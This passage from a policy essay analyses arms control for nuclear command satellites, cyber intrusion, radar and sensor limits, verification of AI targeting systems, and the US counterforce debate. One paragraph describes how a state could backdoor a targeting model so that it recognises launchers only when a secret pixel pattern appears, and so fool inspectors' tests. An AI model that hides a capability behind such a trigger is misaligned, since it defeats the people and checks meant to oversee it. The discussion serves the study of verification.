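Cleobury and Mennesson expect China to object that the United States would benefit most because it has the largest command network. They suggest adding limits on anti-satellite weapons tests and rules for responsible behaviour in space. China's interest in a deal may be growing because it is building an early-warning system. Acton and his colleagues argue that any country preparing to launch under attack should want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm that the attack is real. The more China relied on satellites for that confirmation, the more it would lose if the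 United States attacked them.

The table compares how the two existing agreements and the two proposals would treat four kinds of hostile act.

| Act | 1971 agreement | 1989 agreement | Keep-out zones | Non-targeting promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming a command network from a nearby ship in peacetime | Notice required if it affects missile warning and risks nuclear war | Restricted if it could cause injury or damage | Not covered | Covered only if it affects a protected satellite |
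| Steering a satellite close to a warning satellite | Notice required if there are signs of interference and a risk of nuclear war | Not covered | Forbidden within 700 km, apart from announced crossings | Covered only if the parties define it as an attack |
| Hacking a warning satellite from another continent | Notice required if it risks nuclear war | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if the parties define it as an attack |
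| Destroying a warning satellite in war with a ground-launched missile | Notice required if it risks nuclear war | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |

### Hacking, AI and ground radars

A hacker could shut down a command satellite, or feed its operators false data, without sending anything near it. Cleobury and Mennesson worry that false data could lead a government to respond to an attack that was not happening. They recommend confidence-building measures on cybersecurity as part of any deal. They also think existing cyber talks, which have made more progress than those on space or nuclear weapons, may be the best place to raise the subject.

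The United States and Russia took a small step in this direction in 2013. They arranged for their computer emergency teams to share technical signs of hacking threats, and agreed to use the risk reduction centres to exchange information that might keep a misunderstood cyber incident from causing a crisis. The working group behind the measures stopped meeting after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014.

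A promise not to hack nuclear command systems would be very hard to verify. Spies and saboteurs may use the same access to a network, and an owner who finds an intruder's code may not be able to tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage. If governments promised only not to disrupt the network, intruders could keep that access. A promise not to enter it would be clearer, but governments value this kind of spying because it may reveal preparations for war, and neither side could prove that it had left the other's network. Such a promise might still restrain a government's own hackers, who would need permission from top leaders to break it.

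A government that found an intruder in its warning systems might hesitate to give the notice that the 1971 agreement requires, because the notice would reveal how well the government could detect intrusions. The government could reveal less by saying which function had failed without explaining how it knew.

AI could make intrusion harder to control if it helps attackers search many networks for flaws quickly. A rule against entering command networks would cover any method of entry, so it would not need to mention AI. But software that moved through an enemy's military networks on its own might cross from a conventional system into a nuclear one that used the same equipment. Governments could agree to keep such software out of networks with a nuclear role and to accept responsibility for whatever it did. To comply, they would need to know which networks to avoid, but a list of those networks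 would be very useful to hackers.

Ground-based early-warning radars are easier to list because they are large, fixed and already visible in satellite images. A pact to protect them could follow the one India and Pakistan signed in 1988, which forbids attacks on each other's nuclear facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and requires a yearly exchange of their coordinates. Alberque and colleagues report that the exchanges began in 1992 and have continued through periods of conflict. An attacker would give up more by sparing radars, however, because they may also help defend against conventional missiles, whereas sparing a reactor seldom hurts a military campaign.

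### Satellites that serve conventional forces

Any state that promises to spare a satellite shared by military and civilian users gives up a real military advantage, and such sharing is increasing. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, contrasts the secret, separate command systems of the 1960s with today's space systems, which often serve both.

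*Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes General Chance Saltzman, the head of the US Space Force, asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if the United States spread nuclear command across 400 of them. Spreading it out might protect the system better than a promise not to attack it, and would not need a rival's consent. Most of those satellites would probably be in low orbits, where a 700-kilometre keep-out zone would be unworkable because they would constantly cross other satellites' paths. They would also carry much conventional traffic, which would give an enemy a reason to attack them early in a war. A single flaw in their shared software might expose them all.

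A government could instead put its nuclear communications on separate satellites and ask rivals to spare only those. Rivals would find that promise much easier to keep, but separate satellites would cost more. Some governments may also prefer to keep nuclear and conventional communications on the same satellites, since an enemy's fear of nuclear escalation helps to protect the conventional ones.

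The same incentive could lead a government to claim protection for ordinary military satellites. Carnegie's rules would allow this, because any government-owned satellite in the two orbits could go on the list. Rivals would lose little, since a zone keeps their satellites at a distance but does not stop them from jamming the listed satellite from the ground. Listing everything would also help hide which satellites carried nuclear orders.

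A promise never to attack the listed satellites would be much easier to abuse. A country could list all its military satellites, which would bar its rivals from attacking its conventional forces' satellite communications throughout a war. To limit this, the parties could cap the number of protected satellites or protect only those that warn of attack, although American warning satellites also have conventional uses.

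### Whether the promises would hold in war

Acton and his colleagues intend the keep-out zones to apply in wartime, but nobody could enforce them. They acknowledge that China and Russia seem to want the ability to attack American satellites in high orbits, and that the United States may want to be able to attack Chinese and Russian satellites there. Some strategists see value in attacking command systems to limit the damage an enemy's nuclear forces could do.

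The case for the zones rests on self-interest. A country fighting a conventional war with no plan to attack these satellites has a strong reason to stay away from them, because a careless approach could provoke a nuclear response. Obeying the rule is a small burden and helps to show that its other satellite movements are harmless. A country that does plan to attack with a satellite must either enter the zone, which could give the victim some warning, or fire from outside it.

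This argument is convincing for accidents and misunderstandings, but much weaker when a country wants to destroy a shared satellite to win a conventional war and thinks the nuclear risk is tolerable. Acton and his colleagues hope negotiations would change some of these calculations by letting each government explain how it would interpret such an attack.

The zones might also make an innocent approach more alarming. A satellite that broke down during a war and drifted into a zone would not violate the rule, which forbids only manoeuvring into one. But the other side would see it approaching, and the owner might be unable to prove that it had lost control of the satellite. Requiring owners to report satellites that stop responding would reduce this danger, provided they did so before the drift began to look suspicious.

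Acton and MacDonald want governments to negotiate the zones in peacetime because they think this would be nearly impossible once a war had started. Launch notices offer some evidence that modest arrangements can survive hostility. Washington and Moscow have apparently kept exchanging them during the war in Ukraine, and Russia notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at a Ukrainian city in 2024. But the two countries are not fighting each other directly, and giving notice of a launch does not require either to refrain from attacking a useful target.

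## Verifying limits on sensors and AI targeting

Limits on equipment are easier to check in peacetime than promises about conduct in war, at least when the equipment is large. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the location of large radars and the power of some of them. The 1992 Treaty on Open Skies limited how much detail observation aircraft could record. Both treaties limited sensor hardware, but much of an AI targeting system is software that its owner can change quickly.

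### Radar limits and the Krasnoyarsk violation

Missile interceptors need radars to guide them, and a large radar takes years to build. A limit on radars would therefore give each side early notice if the other began building a nationwide missile defence.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at first let each side defend its capital and one field of missile silos. Around the capital, the defence radars had to stand inside no more than six circular sites, each at most 3 kilometres across. At the silo field, each side could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones. Elsewhere the treaty's negotiators capped the strength of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) defines a radar's "potential" as its average power P in watts multiplied by its antenna area A in square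 metres, and sets a ceiling of three million:

P × A ≤ 3,000,000

An antenna of 100 square metres could therefore emit 30 kilowatts on average. A satellite photograph shows the size of an antenna, and a ship or aircraft that records the radar's signal can estimate its power, so each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory. The cap exempted radars used to track objects in space, verify treaties or give early warning of attack. But any new early-warning radar had to be on the country's edge and face outwards, where it would be badly placed to guide interceptors across the interior.

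In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that construction had begun several years earlier, and that cloud and long winter nights had delayed the discovery. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed anywhere. American officials feared that it would direct interceptors for much of Soviet Asia. Satellites could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, but the two governments could still argue about its purpose.

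Cost seems to have been the real reason for the site. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, reports that a legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister and the General Staff therefore chose to build inland and use space tracking as a cover story. In an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced across Soviet territory.

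The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to dismantle the radar if both sides agreed not to leave the treaty for a set period. He also suggested turning it into an international space research centre. Washington would not conclude a treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it without conditions in September 1989, and a month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition had begun by May 1990, as the newspaper reported in *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), nearly seven years after the satellite found the site.

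The Krasnoyarsk radar violation took seven years to settle, but the radar never entered service. A limit is useful if the other side can notice a violation and respond before the cheater benefits from it. That was possible at Krasnoyarsk, despite slow detection, because construction was even slower.

### Sensor limits under Open Skies

The *Treaty on Open Skies* came into force in 2002 and let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. The treaty limited the ground resolution of each kind of sensor, which is the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground appear separate.

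| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed |
|---|---|
| Photographic and video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres, over a strip at most 25 kilometres wide |

Members checked these caps before the aircraft flew a mission. According to BITS's *Open Skies* (2018), the treaty's commission measured an optical sensor's resolution by photographing a target of black and white bars and finding the narrowest bars the image could separate. A camera records finer detail from lower down, so certification also set a minimum height. A camera that resolved 30 centimetres at 2,000 metres would resolve about 15 centimetres at 1,000 metres, so the crew would have to stay above 2,000. Sensors needed covers that only someone outside the aircraft could remove, to stop the crew collecting images on the way to and from the agreed route. The aircraft could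 not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals, and every sensor had to be a type that all members could buy.

Satellites eventually made the Open Skies Treaty's limit on camera resolution look outdated. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras on one of its aircraft, some Americans objected that the cameras would gather more precise intelligence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies* fact sheet (2017) noted that commercial satellite images already showed detail down to 25 centimetres. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

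The Open Skies Treaty did not limit the software analysts could use on the images after landing. This hardly mattered in 1992, but an AI program could now search every frame for missile launchers within minutes while complying with the treaty's cap on image resolution. The rules on flight frequency and advance notice protected mobile launchers more than the resolution cap did. The treaty allowed 42 flights a year, about one every nine days, and the visiting crew had to declare its route about 24 hours before take-off, which gave the host time to move or cover its launchers. A modern agreement could adopt similar flight quotas and notice requirements even if it did not restrict resolution.

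### The parts of an AI targeting system

An AI targeting system would send data from its sensors to computers, where a trained model would pick out likely launchers or submarines. Operators would check the results and assign weapons. The table shows what another country could observe about each part of the system. The times in the table are rough estimates that assume a government has prepared to cheat.

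| Part | What satellites and other outside sensors could observe | What inspectors or declarations could add | Time to restore a forbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Number, orbits or location, size, radar signals | Resolution and power, tested before launch or installation | Months to years if dismantled; minutes if only switched off |
| Data links | Ground stations, antennas and some radio traffic | Which networks connect, and any agreed delay between them | Minutes to days |
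| Training data | Almost nothing | Contents of declared collections | Minutes from a hidden copy; months if collected again |
| Model | Nothing | Whether a declared file is on a particular computer | Seconds to minutes |
| Computing power | Large data centres, their power supply and cooling | Number of chips and records of their use | Days for a small system; a year or more for a large data centre |
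| Operators | Exercises and activity at some bases | Staff lists, orders and training records | Weeks to months, or less if they train in secret |
| Weapons | Silos, submarines, aircraft and some mobile launchers | Numbers, types and warhead loadings | Years to build; minutes to aim existing missiles elsewhere |

A treaty could constrain the whole system by limiting only one of its seven parts, because the system needs all of them to work. The limited part would have to be easy to see and slow to rebuild, and sensors and weapons fit that description best. But they are also the parts that governments have the most other reasons to keep, and letting governments keep a sensor while banning its use for targeting gives much less protection than banning the sensor itself.

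As a compromise on data links, a country could keep its satellites but agree to hold images of a rival's missile areas for a day before passing them to its armed forces. The images would then be too old for targeting but still useful for counting missiles. Inspectors might confirm during a visit that the delay worked, but an engineer could remove it afterwards by changing a setting.

Operators are harder to replace than software because crews need to practise together before they can find and strike dozens of moving targets at once. Large exercises of this kind would give a rival useful warning, but the rival would probably struggle to tell them from practice against conventional missile launchers, and crews could do much of their training indoors on simulators.

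### Why a software update is harder to detect than a radar

An update that teaches an image program to recognise missile launchers is a file. A model with 100 million adjustable numbers, more than enough to recognise vehicles, takes up about 200 megabytes and would fit on a phone. If the program already recognises lorries, it may need only a few thousand labelled pictures and some hours of further training to recognise launchers too. After the update, the same satellites send data to the same building, and the building's electricity use is about the same as before.

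On-site inspections would help little. Inspectors could use a hash function, the calculation suggested earlier for sealing declarations, to confirm that a computer held the declared version of a program. But a program, unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, can be kept in another building during an inspection, so inspectors could not show that no other version existed elsewhere or that the owner would not install one after they left.

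Inspectors could also test the targeting program on pictures of launchers, but its owner could train it not to recognise them during the test. Suppose it recognised launchers only when 40 chosen pixels formed a secret pattern of light and dark. There would be about a trillion possible patterns, so inspectors would be very unlikely to find the right one by chance. They might instead examine the program's inner workings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, conclude that the methods for doing this are too immature to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

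Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, contrast verifying limits on AI with verifying the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors under that treaty could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, because the two missiles carried different warhead loads. Trained experts from either country could repeat the measurement and expect the same result. No comparable measurement yet exists for how an AI model might respond to new data.

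### Ranking the candidate limits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies are much harder to control than others. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot account for the difference. They attribute it to two more specific properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how closely a rival must look to catch a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy, which determines how many other secrets the rival would learn by looking that closely.

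Limits on ballistic missiles in silos are easier to verify than limits on biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment for medicines and weapons, and inspectors might learn commercial secrets as well as military ones.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences test mentioned earlier comes from *No Losers*, by the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich. Under this test, a capability is worth limiting only if it threatens survivability and can be monitored. A limit on a capability that can be monitored but doesn't threaten survivability may be easy to agree on but achieve very little. The table applies both approaches to five possible limits, starting with the easiest to verify.

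| Candidate limit | Can a rival distinguish the forbidden use? | What else would close inspection expose? | Threat to hidden forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large active sonars on the seabed | Yes, because they are loud and have few other uses | Little | Low, because navies rely on quieter methods |
| Number and resolution of radar satellites | Partly; a rival can count them and record their signals | Some intelligence methods and commercial designs | High for mobile launchers |
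| Passive seabed arrays | Rarely; they make no sound and also help to protect shipping | How well a navy can hear submarines | High for submarines if AI improves listening |
| Links between sensors and weapons | Hardly at all | Much of the network for conventional war | High |
| Targeting algorithms | No | Intelligence data, methods and war plans | High |

A ban on active sonars would be the easiest to verify, but it fails Perkovich's test because it would remove little of the present danger. Limits on algorithms also fail, because they would address more of the danger but be harder to verify. Radar satellites look like the best compromise. They can image the ground through cloud and at night, so a fleet of them could close many of the gaps in surveillance that crews now use to move mobile missile launchers.

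Physics also gives inspectors some help with radar satellites. A camera in orbit only receives light, so someone on the ground cannot tell how sharp its pictures are. A radar satellite has to send out pulses, and anyone beneath it can record them. The finest detail it can separate along the direction of the beam, δ, depends on the range of frequencies in the pulse, B, and the speed of light, c:

δ = c / 2B

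A radar pulse that spans 50 megahertz gives a resolution of 3 metres, the Open Skies limit, while a resolution of 25 centimetres requires 600 megahertz. A country could therefore check a cap on resolution by measuring the pulses with receivers in its own missile areas, without visiting a satellite factory. At 3 metres, a launcher 20 metres long would stretch across about seven points in the image, enough to reveal a large vehicle but often too few to identify it.

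A country could still break the cap suddenly. A satellite built for finer images could keep to the limit for years, then switch to wider-bandwidth pulses in a crisis. The watched country would notice at once but might have only minutes to respond. Some satellites can also form images from the echoes of another satellite's pulses without sending any themselves. A cap on the number of radar satellites would close more of these gaps, since replacing satellites takes longer than changing their settings. It would have to include commercial satellites, which also track ships, floods and sea ice, and their owners would object.

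Perkovich would focus on weapons instead. He thinks AI, cyber tools, small drones and some space systems are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify by methods that rivals would tolerate. He also thinks missiles and other weapons that physically destroy their targets pose the greater threat to nuclear forces. He suggests that Washington offer China talks on limiting interceptors in exchange for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres.

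This makes sense for verification, because an algorithm cannot destroy a launcher by itself. But better tracking reduces the number of weapons an attacker needs. In the earlier calculation for mobile launchers, an attacker that could track a launcher until the moment of firing needed 16 warheads to destroy it, or 1,600 for a force of 100. New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads would have been just too low for that attack. If the attacker could also track the launchers while its missiles were in flight and correct their aim, 100 warheads might be enough, and the same ceiling would give almost no protection. As tracking improved, limits on weapons would need to become much stricter or be combined with some limit on sensors.

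### Chips, data centres and military secrecy

Most proposals for verifying international agreements on AI focus on computing power, because the chips used for advanced AI are physical objects that only a few companies can make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Several treat chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs. Governments would control the supply of chips and track where they went.

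Proposals from 2025 and 2026 add several ways to check how the chips are used. Manufacturers could build in features that report a chip's use, or inspectors could attach monitoring devices to groups of chips. Inspectors could visit large data centres, which satellites can find by their size, power lines and cooling equipment. Governments could also protect staff who report violations. These methods might work reasonably well against a secret project to train one of the world's largest models, because such training needs many thousands of chips running for months.

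Finding missile launchers in satellite images takes little computing power. The largest deployment area that START I allowed was 125,000 square kilometres. Images of that area at half-metre resolution would contain 500 billion pixels, which software could check as about 1.2 million squares of 640 by 640 pixels. If one modern chip could check 100 squares a second, a modest speed for this kind of program, ten chips would finish in about 20 minutes. They would use roughly as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens and would fit in a cupboard at an air base or on a ship.

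Limits on computing power for AI targeting are harder to verify than limits on fissile material. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for quantities of that size. An AI targeting system has no such minimum amount of computing power, and the amount it needs falls as the software improves. If an agreement were strict enough to cover ten chips, inspectors would have to monitor a huge number of ordinary businesses and universities.

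Limits on computing power might matter more if an attacker needed a very large model to combine satellite images with sonar recordings, intercepted signals and years of movement records. Even then, the attacker could adapt a model that a company had already trained for other purposes, and inspectors watching for a new training project would find nothing unusual.

Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle than size. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* takes Coe and Vaynman's argument about the dangers of openness and applies it to AI, warning that the problem is worst where inspectors must enter sites that house both forbidden and permitted work. A military computing centre is an extreme case, because the machines that search for a rival's launchers may also hold intercepted messages, informants' names and plans for conventional war. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival's inspectors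 attach devices to these machines, so a treaty would probably have to exempt classified systems, including the ones that threaten retaliatory forces.

Governments could still inspect civilian data centres to support other AI agreements, and might learn something about how to run inspections. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures as an alternative. For example, military officials could explain which decisions their AI systems are not allowed to make. A rival could not verify the explanation, but might notice if military exercises contradicted it.

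### AI as an aid to inspectors

Using AI to verify limits on missiles is more promising than limiting AI itself. Allison and Herzog describe how the organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by combining data on ground tremors, sound waves in air and water, and radioactive particles. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring, and software can flag anomalies in its surveillance video. Intelligence agencies use pattern-recognition software to search trade and shipping records for illegal purchases of nuclear equipment.

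Agencies have been slow to adopt new detection tools. Allison and Herzog say promising tools may sit unused for years while agencies validate them, negotiate over commercial secrets and address governments' worries about sovereignty. Governments have usually improved their detection methods in bursts after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Meanwhile, those trying to hide a weapons programme can use commercial AI as soon as companies release it.

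The end of New START has made remote verification more urgent. In *Inspections without Inspectors* (2025), Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists propose "cooperative technical means", in which countries would monitor one another without on-site visits but with the monitored country's help. START I included an early version of this idea, requiring crews to show some of their mobile launchers to satellites on request. AI could make such displays more useful by comparing many images of the same base and flagging small changes for analysts.

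Commercial satellites could let more countries take part in verification. Independent researchers used them to find China's new silos, as Korda recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026). AI is well suited to searching a desert for silos, because construction takes months and software can keep comparing new images with old ones.

Of the tasks inspectors performed, counting the warheads under missiles' nose cones would be the hardest to do remotely. A crew would have to remove the cone outdoors while a satellite passed. A warhead about half a metre wide would cover only about two pixels in a good commercial image, but a government satellite might manage the count. According to the Los Angeles Times, the best spy satellites of the 1980s could already resolve objects as small as four inches. The missile's owner would want to cover the warheads to hide their design, and the other side would then want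 proof that each cover hid only one.

Software that counts launchers could also help to target them, but targeting requires greater accuracy. Suppose a program examines 100,000 vehicles a day and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day. If it also finds 45 of the 50 real launchers in the area, fewer than a third of its 145 alarms will be genuine. Analysts verifying a treaty could spend several days checking the alarms. An attacker without time to check them would have to strike all 145 targets, and would still miss the five launchers the program did not find.

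If better software cut the false alarms to ten, the analysts would save some time, but the attacker would need 55 weapons instead of 145. Treaty inspectors therefore have little need for the most accurate or fastest program. They could use an older one on images several weeks old and have people check the results.

The two sides could also write the program together. Each would keep a copy and its hash, run it on the same images and compare the results, so that neither had to trust the other's analysis. They would have to agree on a set of test images. A country with mobile missiles should resist supplying new pictures of its launchers in the field, since its rival could use them to train a better targeting system. Pictures of launchers parked at their bases would be safer and enough for most counting.

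## The case for damage limitation and against restraint

Every proposal described so far would help a rival keep its ability to retaliate. Many American strategists think the United States should instead be able to destroy as much of a rival's nuclear force as possible, and US policy has usually reflected that view. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, quotes the Obama administration's 2013 guidance, which required the military to keep "significant counterforce capabilities against potential adversaries". He also defends counterforce on moral grounds. American governments since the 1970s have refused to target civilians deliberately, and he thinks nuclear war plans should meet the same legal standard as conventional ones.

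This argument supports aiming at military targets, which a country can do without trying to disarm its enemy. Bowen (2026) argues in *Restrain and Hedge* that the United States could stop trying to hit every enemy launcher without having to target cities instead, because strikes on military forces would already inflict immense punishment.

The main academic debate concerns China. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter (2016) advised the United States to give up on limiting the damage China could do in an all-out war. The next year, in *International Security*, Brendan Green, Austin Long and Matthew Kroenig defended damage limitation, and Glaser and Fetter replied (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017). The two sides disagree about whether the United States could limit the damage enough to matter, whether a nuclear advantage helps in a crisis, and whether rivals would return American restraint.

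### Thirty warheads instead of three hundred

If China could land 300 warheads on the United States and American counterforce stopped 90 per cent of them, 30 would still arrive. At 425 kilotons each, they would devastate about the same area as 17 one-megaton warheads. Glaser and Fetter cite calculations from the 1980s that 40 one-megaton weapons could kill 20 per cent of Americans. In proportion, 17 would kill nearly 30 million people at today's population, and probably more, since the first warheads would fall on the largest cities. Without counterforce, all 300 would devastate about the same area as 170 one-megaton warheads, more than four times the number needed to kill a fifth of the population.

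Kroenig would count the difference as an enormous gain. He treats damage as a matter of degree, so saving millions of lives matters however severe the overall destruction, and he says any president would want to protect as much of the country as possible.

Glaser and Fetter agree that those lives have value. But the survivors might face famine and disease in a country that could never recover, and a president who expected 30 nuclear explosions would try just as hard to avoid the war as one who expected 300. On this view, the capability could affect the outcome of a war but not the decisions that led to it. It might also cost hundreds of billions of dollars a decade to insure against a very unlikely event.

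Their more important objection is that trying to limit the damage makes war more likely. Let p₀ be the chance of an all-out war without the capability and D₀ the deaths it would cause, and let p₁ and D₁ be the chance and the deaths with it. The capability saves lives on average only if

p₁ / p₀ < D₀ / D₁

If a counterforce capability cut deaths in a nuclear war from 120 million to 40 million, it would be worth having unless it made war three times as likely. If it cut them only to 108 million, an 11 per cent rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. So Kroenig's claim that any reduction is valuable holds only if pursuing counterforce adds almost nothing to the risk of war, or if counterforce works very well.

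Counterforce works badly against an enemy that fires first. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that damage limitation encourages Russia and China to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can arrive. The American strike would then hit empty silos, and deaths would return to about D₀ even though the risk of war had already risen. Glaser and Fetter expected China to protect itself this way if it had to, by using cheap warning satellites or by authorizing commanders to launch without orders from Beijing.

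Green and Long thought such measures unlikely because authoritarian governments worry about losing control of their own weapons. Soviet leaders, for example, refused to delegate launch authority, and a launch needed the approval of at least three members of the high command. Later evidence supports Glaser and Fetter on one of the two points. bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China* reports signs that China is moving towards launching on warning, but there is no comparable evidence that it has delegated the decision to launch.

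### How long China could hide its launchers

Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of the "fallacy of the last move", which means ending the analysis after the defender's countermeasure as if the attacker could not respond. China can build decoys, but the attacker may be able to distinguish them from real launchers with sensors that record many wavelengths of light. China can send launchers into the mountains, but they would have to use a few steep roads. Tunnels have entrances that American intelligence can look for, and the attacker can use a jammer's signal to decide where to point other sensors. Crews also have to arrange fuel, rest and repairs for a convoy of vehicles, which makes radio silence hard to maintain during weeks of conventional war.

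Glaser and Fetter accepted the criticism and then considered how China could respond. Jammers are cheap, so China could deploy hundreds for every missile and put an identical one on the missile, giving the attacker tens of thousands of possible targets. It could also make real launchers look like decoys, which is easier than making decoys look like real launchers.

Their best example is the Gobi Desert, where a suitable launcher could drive in any direction at 65 kilometres an hour. In the half-hour a missile takes to arrive, the launcher could reach any point in a circle of 3,300 square kilometres. They calculated that all 1,490 warheads on American land- and submarine-based missiles could together cover between 25,000 and 60,000 square kilometres, enough to destroy only 8 to 20 launchers, even if the United States knew exactly where each launcher was when it fired its missiles. Correcting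 the warheads' aim in flight would help the attacker a great deal, but the United States has avoided building missiles that accept instructions after launch because an enemy might jam or redirect them.

In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles and better sensors were making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. Glaser and Fetter quote their qualification that countries with considerable resources can still keep their forces survivable, "albeit with considerable cost and effort". China has those resources. The technical case for damage limitation is therefore much stronger against a small or poor nuclear power than against China or Russia.

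AI strengthens Green and Long's argument about decoys and radio signals, because both problems require sorting large amounts of data. But no improvement in software will change the Gobi calculation unless the United States can correct a warhead's aim in flight.

### Protecting allies and prevailing in crises

The United States promises to defend allies such as Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An adversary may doubt that a president would risk American cities to defend Tokyo. Damage limitation is supposed to make the promise more believable by reducing what the president would risk.

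Green and Long describe a crisis between nuclear powers as a competition in risk-taking. Each step up raises the chance of a catastrophe that nobody fully controls, and the side willing to accept more risk tends to prevail. A simple version of the idea gives a state a benefit V if its opponent backs down and a cost C if the crisis ends in all-out war. It should be willing to run a risk of war p as long as

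p < V / (V + C)

If each side's losses in the war would be 100 times what the dispute is worth, neither should accept a risk of war above about 1 per cent. If damage limitation cuts American losses to 30 times what the dispute is worth, Washington can accept a risk of about 3 per cent, while Beijing's limit stays at about 1 per cent. Green and Long add that the capability does not have to be reliable, as long as Beijing believes that a desperate Washington would be more willing to gamble.

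Glaser and Fetter accept this logic but expect the effect to be small, because American losses would remain very high. They also point out that the stakes may be unequal. If Taiwan were worth three times as much to Beijing as to Washington, China's limit would rise to about 3 per cent as well, and the American advantage would almost vanish.

Green and Long thought their opponents had contradicted themselves. If the threat of American retaliation already deters China from a limited nuclear attack, they asked, why would fear for its own nuclear forces lead it to launch one? Glaser and Fetter answered that the threat would probably deter China, but perhaps not in every war. In a conventional war over something it valued enough, China might consider limited nuclear strikes to make the United States stop, and it would have to consider them sooner if it expected to lose its missiles.

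A related argument is that some of this danger is useful. The Heritage Foundation (2026) describes what the scholar Vipin Narang calls a "downdraft effect", in which instability at the highest level of nuclear war makes an adversary more cautious about starting a smaller war. Glaser and Fetter object that large wars can grow out of small confrontations. Leaders who do not foresee the danger will not be deterred by it, but they will still feel pressure to strike early once the fighting spreads.

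The historical evidence is mixed. Kroenig's research found that states with larger arsenals tended to win nuclear crises, and he says no nuclear-armed state has ever made a military threat to force concessions from one with a superior arsenal. But there have been few such crises, and states with smaller arsenals have taken great risks in other ways. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 when it had far fewer warheads than the United States, and Chinese troops fought Soviet ones on their border in 1969. Moscow's withdrawal of the missiles fits Kroenig's finding, but Moscow also won an American promise not to invade Cuba, so the case does not settle how much the nuclear balance mattered. James Acton and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment call the relationship between nuclear weapons and power "unclear and contested".

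Glaser and Fetter also thought allies could manage without damage limitation because, in their 2016 judgment, American and Japanese conventional forces could prevent China from winning a major war. China's armed forces have grown much stronger since, which weakens this argument. Bowen's reply to the argument about allies holds up better. A president would try to limit damage only when deterrence had already mostly failed, and the prospect of several warheads landing on American cities might still stop him from acting for an ally. The American commitment to allies may also be less firm than these arguments assume. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy makes no explicit promise to extend nuclear deterrence to allies.

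### Bargaining chips and the cost of competing

Some opponents of unilateral restraint want arms control but think the United States must build more weapons to get it. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025) observes that Russia and China expanded their arsenals for over a decade while the United States mostly replaced old weapons with similar numbers of new ones. This gave Russia and China little reason to negotiate limits. He proposed that the United States add 25 to 50 deployed warheads when New START expired, develop new missiles, and offer a treaty with equal limits for all three countries.

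Cooper thinks a similar approach helped to produce the 1972 missile defence treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and START I, though he admits that cause and effect are hard to establish. American missiles in Europe were not the only cause of the 1987 treaty, which also depended on a better method of inspection and a Soviet leader willing to overrule his generals.

A bargaining chip is useful only if its owner is willing to trade it away. Cooper accepts this and says that pursuing nuclear superiority would "all but rule out" arms control. His argument therefore conflicts with that of Kroenig, who wants the United States to keep its advantage permanently. Beijing cannot easily tell whether a US buildup is meant to gain leverage or superiority.

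Cooper's treaty would do little for survivability. It would ban or tightly limit mobile intercontinental missiles, so China would have to rely more on silos and submarines.

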